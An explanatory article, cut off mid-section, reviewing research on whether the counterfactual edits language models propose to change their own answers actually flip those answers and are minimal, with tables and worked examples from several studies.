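# Do the edits a language model proposes to change its own answer work, and are they as small as they could be?

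## What it means for a proposed edit to be valid and minimal

A counterfactual explanation of a decision names a change to the facts that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected applicant that she earns £30,000 a year and would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The applicant learns what the decision depended on, but nothing about the program that made it. The paper is about automated decisions in general, and it uses an optimisation method outside the classifier to search for the right change.

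Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can both classify a text (for example, judge whether a review is favourable or a patient is at high risk) and write one. A user can therefore ask the model which change to the input would have made it answer differently. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, an edited version of the input that, according to the model, would have led it to give another answer. Getting one takes only a single request and no access to the model's internals. The model may be wrong, but anyone with access to it can check the reply, which is not true of most of what a model writes about itself.

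### The three-step test

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate the check with a job application. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a CV and asked whether the candidate suited a senior software engineering post. The model answered no. They then asked it for an edit of five words or fewer that would change the answer to yes, and it changed the candidate's bachelor's degree from biology to computer science. Finally, they gave the model the edited CV and the original question in a new session, and it answered yes.

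In all the experiments on this subject, the model answers, proposes an edit, and then answers again on the edited input. Using a new session, or fresh context, for the second answer matters because the old one contains a request for a CV that would get a yes, and the model may answer yes for that reason alone. In later experiments, leaving the earlier conversation in the context did change the results. The question also has to stay the same. Madsen and colleagues used one prompt template before and after the edit, so that any change in the answer comes from the change in the input.

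A model *f* gives the answer *f(x)* to an input *x*. The tester picks a different target answer *y′*, and the model writes an edited input *x′* to produce it. The edit is valid if *f(x′)* = *y′*, and the flip rate is the share of proposed edits that are valid. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) defines validity this way, but others count any change of answer as a success. The definitions are equivalent when there are two possible answers, but not when there are three. For example, an edit meant to change the model's answer from negative to positive may change it to neutral, which only the second definition counts as a success.

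Validity is half of what a good counterfactual needs. The full requirement, as Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, state it, is an optimisation problem:

minimise *d(x, x′)* over all possible inputs *x′*, subject to *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*

Here *d* is a measure of the distance between two inputs. An edit is minimal if it is valid (the condition on the right) and no other valid edit is closer to the original (the minimisation). An edit that doesn't flip the answer is therefore not minimal, however small it is.

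### An invented case

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a patient whose systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) is 135 mmHg. The example here uses the same patient, but the other details are invented. Suppose a model answers "high risk" for this patient at any reading of 128 or above and "low risk" below that, with everything else in the record held fixed. The decision boundary separates the inputs the model answers one way from those it answers the other way, so here it lies between 127 and 128. A clinician who does not know this asks the model what reading would have produced "low risk".

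If the model proposes 110, the edit is valid, because the model does answer "low risk" at 110. It is not minimal, because it overshoots by 17 points. A drop of 8 points would be enough, but the clinician would naturally and wrongly conclude that it takes 25, and that the model would still class the patient as high risk at 120. She might then dismiss a treatment that lowers the pressure by ten points as too weak to change the model's answer.

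A proposal of 132 looks more precise but is worse, because the model still answers "high risk" at 132. The clinician would wrongly conclude that three points are enough and that the patient is just over the threshold. Mayne describes the practical danger in a blog summary that shares the paper's title, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In his example, a clinician prescribes drugs to lower the pressure slightly and the predicted change in risk doesn't happen, when a better explanation might have pointed to a different treatment.

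The minimal edit is 127. A proposal of 132 fails the re-test because the answer doesn't flip. A proposal of 110 passes even though it changes more than necessary, so a tester who measures only the flip rate would give it full marks.

### Why the edit should be small

The demand for closeness has a precedent in David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973), which Mayne and colleagues cite along with Wachter's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Lewis held that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true, roughly, when C holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds, where "closest" means most similar. For example, when we ask what would have happened had a glass fallen, we consider worlds much like ours except that the glass falls, and ignore those in which bubble wrap appears around it on the way down.

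Lewis starts with a supposition and asks what follows from it, whereas someone constructing a counterfactual explanation starts with an outcome and looks for the nearest supposition that produces it. In both cases, the supposition should include no unnecessary differences. If an edit lowers a patient's blood pressure and also makes the patient twenty years younger, the clinician cannot tell which change produced the new outcome.

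In Lewis's theory, several worlds can be equally close, and likewise an input can have several minimal edits. There may also be no closest world, and so no minimal edit. If the invented model accepted readings with any number of decimals, 127.9 would be a closer valid edit than 127, 127.99 would be closer still, and so on without end. Whole-number readings avoid this problem, as does text, because it changes by whole characters.

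Wachter and colleagues had more practical reasons. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better one. They argued that a counterfactual should contain a minimal amount of information capable of altering the decision, and that people should not need to understand the system's internal logic to use it. Telling an applicant that she needed £15,000 more gives her something to act on, which a description of several million parameters would not.

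They did not claim that the smallest change is always the most useful one. They often preferred several different counterfactuals to a single closest one, because the smallest change may involve something the person cannot alter. The smallest change may also be unrealistic. For example, tiny changes to an image, barely visible to a person, can flip the label an image classifier assigns.

Which edit is smallest also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, and for each student they looked for the closest record for which the network predicted an average grade. One student had a prior grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39. With a plain squared distance, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. When they scaled each feature by its usual spread, the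 grade average did not change and the exam score fell to 34.

These are good reasons for care when the purpose is advice. They matter less when the purpose is to find out what a model's answer depended on, because a small edit that changes the answer is informative even if nobody could make that edit in real life. The tester should still tell the model clearly which measure of distance counts.

Validity and minimality are each easy to achieve alone. To flip its verdict on a hostile film review, a model can replace the whole review with a rave. That edit will nearly always be valid, but it shows only that the model recognises praise. Madsen and colleagues noticed the same loophole in a related kind of explanation, where the model blacks out the words it needed for its answer. Blacking out the whole paragraph would pass the test but explain nothing, though they did not see models do this. Making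 a small edit is even easier, since changing a comma requires no knowledge of the model. To make edits that are both valid and minimal reliably across many inputs, a model needs some way of working out where its own decision boundary lies.

### What a flip is evidence of

An edit is judged against the model's own answer. Even if a cardiologist would have put the patient at 135 in the low-risk group, making the model's answer wrong, the edit to 127 still correctly shows what would change that answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues follow an earlier argument by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg that human labels should not be used in such a test, because they bring in people's views of what the model ought to do.

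Basing the target on the correct label can also invalidate the test. Suppose the model misreads a favourable review as negative. If the tester asks for an edit that makes the review negative, the opposite of its correct label, the model can return the text unchanged and pass. Madsen and colleagues avoided this by discarding every input that the model had misclassified. Kalyvas and colleagues instead chose a target that differed from the model's own first answer. This seems better because it keeps the mistaken answers in the sample, and those are often the ones a user most wants explained.

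A successful flip is limited evidence of how the model works. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests of this general type, which change inputs and compare outputs, measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, which they call self-consistency. Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the computation that produces the answer and the one that produces the explanation may differ, and may not even share parameters.

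Madsen and colleagues, who call edits that pass the three-step test "faithful", describe how a model could flip its own answer without drawing on any knowledge of itself. A model that imitates people well enough, both when it judges a review and when it rewrites one, could do this by swapping "terrible" for "great", which would flip almost any reader's verdict. An edit is behaviourally faithful if the model does what the edit implies it would do. To be internally faithful, the edit must also reflect the process that led to the original answer. The three-step test measures behavioural faithfulness. Kalyvas and colleagues, who call the flip rate "faithfulness", likewise treat their results as evidence about behaviour and warn against reading them as access to internal reasoning.

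An edit that fails to change the model's answer is in one way more conclusive than one that succeeds, because it shows that the model's behaviour was not as the edit implied, whatever happened inside the model. But this result applies only to that edit. Madsen and colleagues point out that a differently worded request, or another sample from the same model, might have produced an edit that worked.

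### Distance in free text

The distance between two blood pressure readings is the difference between them. For text, the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer text so that edits to a tweet and to a long review are comparable. The result ranges from zero, when nothing has changed, to one, when nothing of the original remains. Kalyvas and colleagues subtract this figure from one and report the result as closeness.

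Suppose a model labels an invented review, "The plot was dull", as negative. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes one word in four, a distance of 0.25, or 0.38 if measured in characters. Inserting "not" before "dull" adds one word to make five, a distance of 0.20, or 0.19 in characters. Both edits would probably flip the answer. "The plot was full" is only one letter away from the original, a distance of 0.06, but we can't know whether the model would label it positive without testing it. Edit distance also doesn't measure meaning, so adding "not" counts as a slight change. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares numerical representations of what the two texts mean.

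One closer edit that works is enough to show that an edit is not minimal, but proving that it is minimal requires ruling out every closer edit, and the number of these grows quickly with length. In a 100-word review, with a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about a million ways to replace one word and nearly 500 billion ways to replace two, before counting insertions and deletions. To prove that a three-word edit was the smallest possible, a tester would have to try all of these on the model. Nobody does this, so the closest valid edit in free text is normally unknown. Kalyvas and colleagues state that they do not claim their edits are minimal over all possible texts. Researchers studying free text can measure how much of the input valid edits changed, say 14% on average, but they cannot tell whether 3% would have been enough.

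Mayne and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using a small input space. They described people and houses by two to four features each, which left fewer than 2,000 possible inputs per task, and asked the model about every one. This gave them the whole decision boundary, so they could calculate each valid edit's excess distance, which is how much farther it goes than the closest edit that works. They measured this using Gower's distance, a standard measure for tabular records.

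## The first tests on text: edits that often flip the answer

Before chat models, text counterfactuals usually came from a second model that was largely independent of the classifier, which only filtered the suggestions. Madsen and colleagues saw little reason to think that such edits represented the classifier's behaviour. A model that writes edits to change its own answer uses the same weights to classify and to write, so it could in principle draw on its own classifying behaviour. Madsen's team tested how often these edits work in early 2024, and a Stockholm University team ran another test later that year. In both experiments, some models reliably flipped their own verdicts on film reviews but did much worse on other tasks.

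### Five models and four tasks

Madsen and colleagues tested five open chat models: two sizes of Llama 2 (7 billion and 70 billion parameters), two of Falcon (7 billion and 40 billion), and one of Mistral (7 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and model size is usually measured by how many there are. The researchers left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI updates them often and nobody could have reproduced the results.

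The largest dataset, IMDB, has 25,000 film reviews in its test set, which the models had to label by sentiment. RTE has 277 pairs of texts, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second. The other two, bAbI-1 (1,000 items) and MCTest (600), contain multiple-choice questions about short stories. The model could edit only the main passage, not the question or the choices.

For reviews, the standard prompt told the model to make the paragraph's sentiment, for example, "positive" with as few edits as possible. It set no upper limit on edits, unlike the CV example, which had a five-word cap. With the larger Llama 2, the researchers also tried asking for "the opposite" sentiment without naming it, and asking how "you" or "a human" would classify the text. Combining these choices gave six versions of the request.

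Madsen and colleagues reported the flip rates in charts. Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently successful only on film reviews, and Falcon did not do well on any task. Larger models generally did better, but not in Falcon's case. The failures on bAbI-1 are surprising because, as they note, only two words in each story matter to a human reader, a person and a place. For example, if a story puts Mary in the kitchen and the target answer is "garden", changing "kitchen" to "garden" should be enough.

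The wording of the request made little difference on reviews. The standard prompt asked for a positive text, not one that the model itself would call positive, and the researchers made this request in a separate session where the model could not see its earlier answer. Only the "you" version asked the model about its own behaviour. If models had special knowledge of how they classify reviews and used it only when asked about themselves, that version should have done better. The result is consistent with the model flipping reviews by imitating people, but a model with self-knowledge could also use it whatever the wording.

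Comparisons between the five models are less reliable. Madsen and colleagues discarded the inputs each model misclassified, so each was tested on a different set, and they took only one sample per request. But they wanted to know what an ordinary user could rely on, who would ask once, in whatever words came to mind, and probably not check the reply. They concluded that people should not trust models' explanations of themselves in general.

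### One review from request to re-test

The paper prints one case in full, in which Llama 2 70B classifies a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film "awful", objects that it seems to take place in America and that Ned has an Irish accent, and ends by calling it the worst film they have seen in a long time. In the first session, the model labelled the review negative.

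In the second session, the researchers gave the model the review and asked for a positive version with as few edits as possible. The model wrote a new review of about 90 words, compared with about 50 in the original. In it, the film brings Kelly's story to life "in a thrilling way", the accent is an artistic liberty, and the American feel adds to a "wild west atmosphere". It ends by recommending the film to anyone interested in Australian history.

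In the third session, the model classified the new version as "positive" using the original prompt, so Madsen and colleagues counted the edit as faithful.

A user would learn very little from this edit. The model removed or reversed every complaint at once, so the user couldn't tell whether the word "awful", the accent or the setting had produced the negative label. The request for few edits had no visible effect.

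The paper also prints the results of the other five requests for this review. Three produced similar rewrites. For the other two, which asked for the opposite sentiment without naming it, the model kept the original sentences and replaced words within them. In one of these versions, "awful" became "fantastic" and "worst" became "best", but the model also swapped Australia and America and made Kelly's story "unimportant" to Australians. This version's word-level edit distance from the original is about 0.2, compared with more than 0.8 for the 90-word rewrite. All six versions passed the re-test. As Madsen and colleagues report, the wording of the request barely affected whether edits to reviews worked, but for this review, how much the model changed varied greatly between requests.

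Even the closer version probably changed more than it needed to. Replacing only "awful" and "worst" might have flipped the label, or the remaining complaints might have kept it negative. The only way to find out is to test that smaller edit on the model.

### Food recalls and film reviews

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, measured how much the edits changed the text. They pointed out that similar studies sometimes overlook the requirement that edits be small, and cited Madsen's paper as an example. They used three small open models: Google's Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion.

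One task used 200 titles of official food recalls, averaging about 95 characters. The model had to assign each recall to one of six causes, such as a biological hazard, an allergen or a foreign body. The other task used excerpts of one to three sentences from 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative. After the model answered, the researchers asked it in the same chat for a version that would "flip your assessment" while changing as few words as possible. They did not name a target label, and any change of answer counted as a success.

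Their main measure of similarity is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that match in the same order in both texts, divided by the texts' average length. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no tokens in common score 0. Randl and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, and BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. BARTScore is at most zero, and lower values mean less similar texts. All similarity figures are averages over valid edits only.

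| Task | Model | Flip rate | Similarity | ROUGE-L | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls | Gemma 2B | 11% | 0.95 | 0.75 | −2.37 |
| Food recalls | Gemma 7B | 41% | 0.94 | 0.73 | −2.41 |
| Food recalls | Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.97 | 0.86 | −2.46 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 2B | 39% | 0.53 | 0.25 | −3.17 |
| Film reviews | Gemma 7B | 95% | 0.67 | 0.49 | −2.55 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 94% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.69 |

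On film reviews, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 had almost the same flip rate, but Gemma changed far more of the text. Its edits had a similarity of 0.67 to the originals, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3. When the edit and the original are the same length, a third of the tokens have no match at 0.67, and 15% have none at 0.85.

Llama 3's valid edits to food recalls stay closer to the original text than its edits to film reviews when measured by matching tokens, but less close when measured by BARTScore. This may be because a recall title is short and its meaning depends on one or two words, so replacing the hazard leaves most of the text in place but changes what it is about.

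Randl and colleagues concluded that valid edits were highly similar to the originals. That holds for the food recalls and for Llama 3's edits to film reviews, but it overstates the similarity of the Gemma models' edits to film reviews. The similarity figures also leave out the edits that failed. For Gemma 2B on food recalls, the average similarity of 0.95 covers only about 22 of 200 edits.

### Finding the right word without changing the answer

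The flip rates on food recalls were low even though a change to any of the five other labels counted as a success. When Randl and colleagues read the failed edits, they found that all three models could pick out the important words but did not consistently replace them with evidence for a different answer. Given a recall for salmonella, the Gemma models tended to put the word in bold without replacing it. Llama 3 replaced it with another hazard of the same class, such as E. coli. That edit is small and in the right place, but it doesn't change the label because E. coli is also a biological hazard.

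A second test partly supports this reading. The researchers treated the words a model changed in its edit as the ones it had marked as important. They hid the words of the original text a fifth at a time, starting with the marked ones, and asked the model to classify what was left. They also did this in reverse order. If the marked words mattered, the answer should change early in the first case and late in the second. On food recalls, Llama 3's edits did well in this test even though only 29% of them flipped the answer. The Gemma models' edits were among the worst explanations tested, although Gemma 7B's flipped the answer more often, 41% of the time. So an edit can show which words an answer depends on without being a valid counterfactual, and a model that produces more valid edits isn't necessarily better at locating those words.

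Randl and colleagues suggested that naming a target class in the prompt could help. For example, a model told to change a biological hazard into a foreign body would be less likely to replace one bacterium with another. But Madsen's standard prompt named the target, and the larger Llama 2 still succeeded consistently only on reviews. The models and tasks differed, so this result doesn't test the suggestion directly, but it makes it unlikely that naming the target would solve the problem completely.

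The models were also much worse at classifying food recalls than film reviews. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false labels into a number between 0 and 1, were between 0.30 and 0.36 for food recalls and at least 0.89 for film reviews. A model with a poor understanding of the categories may have trouble both classifying a text and editing it to fit another category. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the tasks, such as the number of labels and the length of the texts.

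### Checking each edit before trusting it

Randl and colleagues still thought counterfactuals were promising, because a user can check each one by giving it back to the model. They advised checking every one. This is clearly necessary for food recalls, where most edits failed. It also matters for film reviews, where about one in twenty edits from the two larger models failed, because a user can't tell from an edit's fluency whether it worked.

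*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to three tasks and to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and again found that proposed edits did not always change the answer. The researchers therefore asked the model for several candidate edits at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and tested each one on the model. They also gave a formula for estimating how many tries this takes. On average, their method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that runs the model on many altered copies of an input to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer.

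If every attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a valid edit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Llama 3, with a 29% success rate on food recalls, would need nine attempts for a 95% chance of a valid edit, and Gemma 2B, at 11%, would need 26. These assumptions won't hold exactly for real texts. If a model keeps replacing one bacterium with another in a particular recall, further attempts may add little, and a higher temperature also changes the chance of success.

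This procedure is sensible for someone who wants a working counterfactual. But a valid edit found this way is weaker evidence that the model knows what would change its answer, because re-testing helps find the edit. A model with no knowledge of its own behaviour could still produce a valid edit if it made enough varied attempts.

### What a high flip rate could hide

None of these experiments had a known closest valid edit for comparison. Madsen and colleagues recorded whether an edit worked but not how much it changed the text. The printed examples show that rewrites like the one about Ned Kelly were counted as successes on film reviews, but not how common they were.

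Randl's similarity scores are only partial evidence of whether the edits were as small as they could be. Llama 3's average of 0.85 means that it usually kept most of a review, but smaller edits might also have worked. A low score doesn't prove that an edit was larger than necessary, because some reviews may contain so many separate complaints that any valid edit has to change a lot. Gemma 7B averaged 0.67, while Llama 3 flipped its answers about as often with much smaller changes to the same 200 excerpts. This suggests that Gemma changed more than it needed to, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the two models have different decision boundaries.

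Kalyvas and colleagues later repeated the 2024 tests on ten models, using much the same procedure. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues calculated the smallest edit that would change a model's answer. They found that when models proposed edits that worked, those edits were typically larger than necessary.

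## Seven open models on six text datasets

In the 2024 experiments, models reliably flipped their own answers only on film reviews. In work presented at EMNLP in November 2025, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, where the answer is a number rather than a label. They also re-tested the edits both in a fresh context and with the earlier conversation still included.

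The paper's first preprint (February 2025) and its revision (September 2025) report different numbers. The numbers below come from the revision unless the text mentions the preprint.

### Six tasks and two kinds of request

DiscrimEval contains 70 invented decisions about a person, such as whether she should receive a medical treatment, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. The researchers made the person a 20-year-old white woman in every case. FolkTexts describes people from US census data, and the model decides whether each of them earns more than $50,000 a year. In a set of financial tweets, the model labels each tweet bullish, bearish or neutral. SST2 consists of one-sentence film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. In MGNLI, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and it may edit only the second sentence. GSM8K contains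 school maths problems whose answers are positive whole numbers. The researchers used 250 problems from GSM8K and 250 examples per label from each of the other datasets except DiscrimEval.

Six of the seven models are a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 and 24 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion). The seventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a reasoning model, trained to write out its working before it answers.

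After the model gave its first answer, the researchers chose a different answer as the target. For datasets with two labels, the target was the other label, and for those with three, it was one of the remaining two, picked at random. For GSM8K, the target was the model's own answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10, whether or not the model's answer was correct.

They then asked for the edit in the same conversation. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked for a revised text that would produce the target, with no limit on the changes. On four datasets the prompt referred to "your answer", but on reviews and tweets they asked for a text with, for example, positive sentiment. A model could follow the prompt for those two tasks without considering its own behaviour.

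With the rationale-guided prompt, the model first listed the words, phrases or sentences that had led to its answer, then altered only those, following an instruction to change as little as possible.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues reported several measures for each model and task:

- Gen is the percentage of requests that produced a usable edit. They discarded replies that were too short to be a full revision, such as anything under 60 words on FolkTexts.
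- Val is the percentage of usable edits that produced the target answer in a fresh context, which is the flip rate in its stricter sense.
- Val with context is the same percentage when the first answer and the request for the edit are still in the conversation.
- Edit distance is a percentage of the longer text's length, averaged over valid edits only.

Because Val leaves out the requests that produced no usable edit, a model can score well on it with very few edits.

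### Results with the unconstrained prompt

Each cell gives the flip rate in a fresh context, then the average edit distance of the valid edits, both as percentages. The temperature was 0, so each model always picked the most likely next word.

| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | Tweets | SST2 | GSM8K | MGNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56 / 63 | 20 / 68 | 72 / 78 | 68 / 89 | 6 / 61 | 58 / 73 |
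| Llama 70B | 94 / 34 | 67 / 35 | 87 / 60 | 92 / 67 | 16 / 52 | 87 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 / 34 | 94 / 25 | 90 / 64 | 96 / 75 | 8 / 57 | 58 / 74 |
| Mistral 24B | 87 / 16 | 54 / 32 | 78 / 59 | 97 / 68 | 13 / 57 | 85 / 77 |
| Gemma 9B | no edits | no edits | 84 / 63 | 98 / 77 | 9 / 62 | 80 / 78 |
| Gemma 27B | 86 / 26 | 100 / 40 | 75 / 67 | 99 / 77 | 5 / 59 | 72 / 76 |
| R1 32B | 78 / 53 | 44 / 42 | 77 / 62 | 95 / 73 | 14 / 63 | 81 / 78 |

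Film reviews are again the easiest task, and every model except the smallest Llama flipped its answer on more than 90% of them. The models differ most on the census descriptions, where Gemma 27B flipped its answer every time and Mistral 24B, a model of similar size, did so about half the time.

Gemma 9B produced no usable edits on two tasks. When the researchers let it think step by step before answering, it produced them for 89% of DiscrimEval scenarios and 94% of FolkTexts descriptions, so its initial failures were probably due to how it handled one style of prompt.

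Flip rates are far lower on GSM8K than on the other datasets, between 5% and 16%. In the first preprint, the range was 0% to 13%. The test can't establish whether models' self-knowledge is weakest in arithmetic.

### A maths problem that should come to 25

One example in the Dehghanighobadi preprint is a word problem about Ken, who is packing a box for his brother. He adds jelly beans until the box weighs 2 pounds, then enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally enough gummy worms to double the weight. The 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly answered 16 pounds, since 2 tripled is 6, plus 2 is 8, and doubled is 16.

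The researchers asked the model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3 and changed nothing else. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22 (3 tripled is 9, plus 2 is 11, doubled is 22). When given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered 26.

The model wrote a problem whose answer isn't 25, and then solved it incorrectly. The target was also awkward because the last step doubles the weight, so whole numbers of pounds always give an even total. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25 if the problem were solved correctly.

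The example in the revised paper has the same structure. A man eats two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, which makes 48 slices, and the target is 50. The model gave one of the small pizzas two extra slices and also added a third small pizza. The extra slices alone would have been a smaller edit and would have reached the target. With both changes, the correct answer became 58, and the model answered 54.

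A model that writes a clearly positive sentence in a film review will almost certainly label it positive, but for maths it normally has to write a problem whose correct answer is the target and then solve it correctly. If a model managed each step 40% of the time (an invented figure) and the two were independent, 16% of its edits would be valid, which matches the best result in the table. The prompt made both steps harder by telling the model to answer with only a final whole number and no working. The target is also much narrower on GSM8K, because the model has to reach one particular number, whereas any change of answer is a success when there are two labels.

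A model with perfect arithmetic and no knowledge of itself would score 100% on this task. A model with poor arithmetic would need to predict its own errors to do well. For instance, it would have to foresee that it would answer 26 to the revised jelly bean problem, and find another revision to which it would answer 25, correctly or not. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model failed at arithmetic or at predicting its own answers.

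The researchers solved 50 edited problems per model by hand to check whether the correct answer was the target. Models that wrote more correct problems also tended to have more valid edits in a fresh context (rank correlation 0.76, p = 0.05). This fits the view that arithmetic explains much of the result, but the correlation appears to be based on only seven data points, one for each model.

### Checking an edit in the same conversation

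Someone who asks a chat assistant for an edit will probably test it by pasting it back into the same chat, but on GSM8K this test is badly misleading. In the first preprint, none of Mistral 24B's edits were valid in a fresh context, but 86% were valid when the context still included the earlier conversation. In the revision, the figures are 13% and 87%.

The table compares the two checks on maths problems and on film reviews, again in per cent and with the unconstrained prompt.

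| Model | GSM8K, fresh | GSM8K, same chat | SST2, fresh | SST2, same chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 6 | 48 | 68 | 58 |
| Llama 70B | 16 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 30 | 96 | 97 |
| Mistral 24B | 13 | 87 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemma 9B | 9 | 65 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma 27B | 5 | 85 | 99 | 85 |
| R1 32B | 14 | 50 | 95 | 81 |

The rise on GSM8K probably occurs because models copy the target from the earlier request without solving the problem, as Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suggest. In the problems they checked by hand, the correlation between correct and valid edits was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the models could see the conversation, which is consistent with this explanation.

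This makes the check nearly useless for a user of Mistral 24B. Out of 100 edits to maths problems, 87 would pass in the same chat, but at most 13 of those would also pass in a new one, so at least 85% of the apparent successes would be false.

A user can't fix this by distrusting every pass, because edits that work can also look like failures. On film reviews, Llama 70B's flip rate fell from 92% to 58% with the conversation in view, so at least a third of its edits worked but would have been judged failures. On tweets, Llama 8B's fell from 72% to 18%. Copying the target can't explain these falls. The models may have stuck to their first answers, which were also in the conversation, but the experiment doesn't show this. Across the 42 combinations of model and task, the flip rate rose with context in 28, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 4, including the two for which Gemma 9B had produced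 no edits.

Mayne and colleagues cite this result as their reason for testing edits only in a new context. Some models wrote the target answer into the edited text, which biased the result even in a new context. The researchers removed these answer tags before the re-test, and anyone checking an edit by hand should do the same.

The researchers also looked for signs that might reveal a failed edit without a re-test. On GSM8K, valid edited problems were no easier or harder to read than invalid ones. The difference in length between valid and invalid edits varied too much across models and tasks to give a general rule, so a fresh re-test remains the only dependable check.

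### Model size and reasoning

In the first preprint's table, the larger models tended to produce valid edits at a higher rate than the smaller ones from the same family. Three families and six tasks give 18 comparisons, and the larger model is ahead in 12, behind in 5 and level in 1. The preprint's text says the opposite, that smaller models tended to do better. It names MGNLI as an exception where the larger Gemma does better, but in the table the larger Gemma scores 23% on that task and the smaller one 91%. Both statements would fit the table if the sizes were swapped, so this was probably a writing mistake.

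Some of the 18 comparisons are also based on very few edits. In the preprint, Gemma 9B produced usable edits for 16% of the DiscrimEval scenarios (about 11 edits) and 0.2% of the FolkTexts descriptions (one edit).

In the revision, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues replaced the claim with "a mixed trend". The larger model is now ahead in 13 of the 18 comparisons and behind in 5. Two of those 13 are the tasks on which Gemma 9B produced no edits, and without them the count is 11 to 5. Several of the remaining gaps are small, such as 98% against 99% on film reviews. If we count only the comparisons whose confidence intervals don't overlap, the larger model is ahead in 7 and behind in 4.

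Whether the larger model does better varies a lot by family. Llama 70B beat Llama 8B on all six tasks, usually by a wide margin. Mistral 24B beat Mistral 7B on four of six, and Gemma 27B beat Gemma 9B on only one of the four tasks where both produced edits. With the rationale-guided prompt, the larger and smaller models won eight comparisons each overall, and Mistral 7B beat Mistral 24B on every task.

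The results therefore support an advantage for the larger Llama, especially with the unconstrained prompt, but not a general rule about size. The Llama result isn't purely about size either, since the two models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3). Kalyvas and colleagues later ran a better test, comparing several sizes within each of two model families.

The reasoning model did no better overall than the others. Its flip rate was lower than those of the two models closest to it in size, Gemma 27B and Mistral 24B, on DiscrimEval, FolkTexts and film reviews. It beat both only on GSM8K, with 14% against 13% for Mistral 24B. At a temperature of 0.5, its GSM8K flip rate rose to 27%, while no other model got above 13% with the same prompt. Extra reasoning may help with arithmetic, even if it doesn't help much elsewhere.

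This is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because the researchers tested only one reasoning model and limited every reply to 500 tokens, which leaves little room for the long working such models usually write. They also asked all seven models to think step by step when answering, which by their calculation raised the average flip rate across all models and tasks from 69% to 75%. Mayne and colleagues tested reasoning models on tabular data, where they could also measure whether the edits were too large.

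### How much of the text the models changed

The unconstrained prompt had no instruction to keep edits small, and the models often made large ones. On film reviews, the average distance of valid edits was between 67% and 89%. These distances are high partly because the reviews are short. Replacing a few words in a review of one short sentence changes most of its characters. The DiscrimEval scenarios and census descriptions are much longer, and their distances are mostly lower.

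The size of the edits differed between models even on the same task, and text length can't explain those differences. On DiscrimEval, Mistral 24B flipped 87% of its answers with edits averaging 16% of the text. Mistral 7B flipped 82% with edits twice as large, and R1 flipped 78% with edits more than three times as large. As with the film reviews in Randl's experiment, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that some models changed more text than they had to.

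The absolute distances may be unreliable. Llama 70B's valid edits to maths problems had an average distance of 5% in the first preprint and 52% in the revision. The revision used a different sample of problems and higher numerical precision, but neither seems likely to cause a tenfold increase. The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with the printed examples, where the jelly bean edit changed one digit in a paragraph and the pizza edit changed about a fifth of the text, although neither edit was valid and so neither counts towards the average. Comparisons between models within one version are safer than any single percentage.

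### Asking for the reasons first

The rationale-guided prompt was meant to keep edits close to the original by confining them to the words that mattered to the model's answer. If a model can correctly identify those words, changing only them should change its answer.

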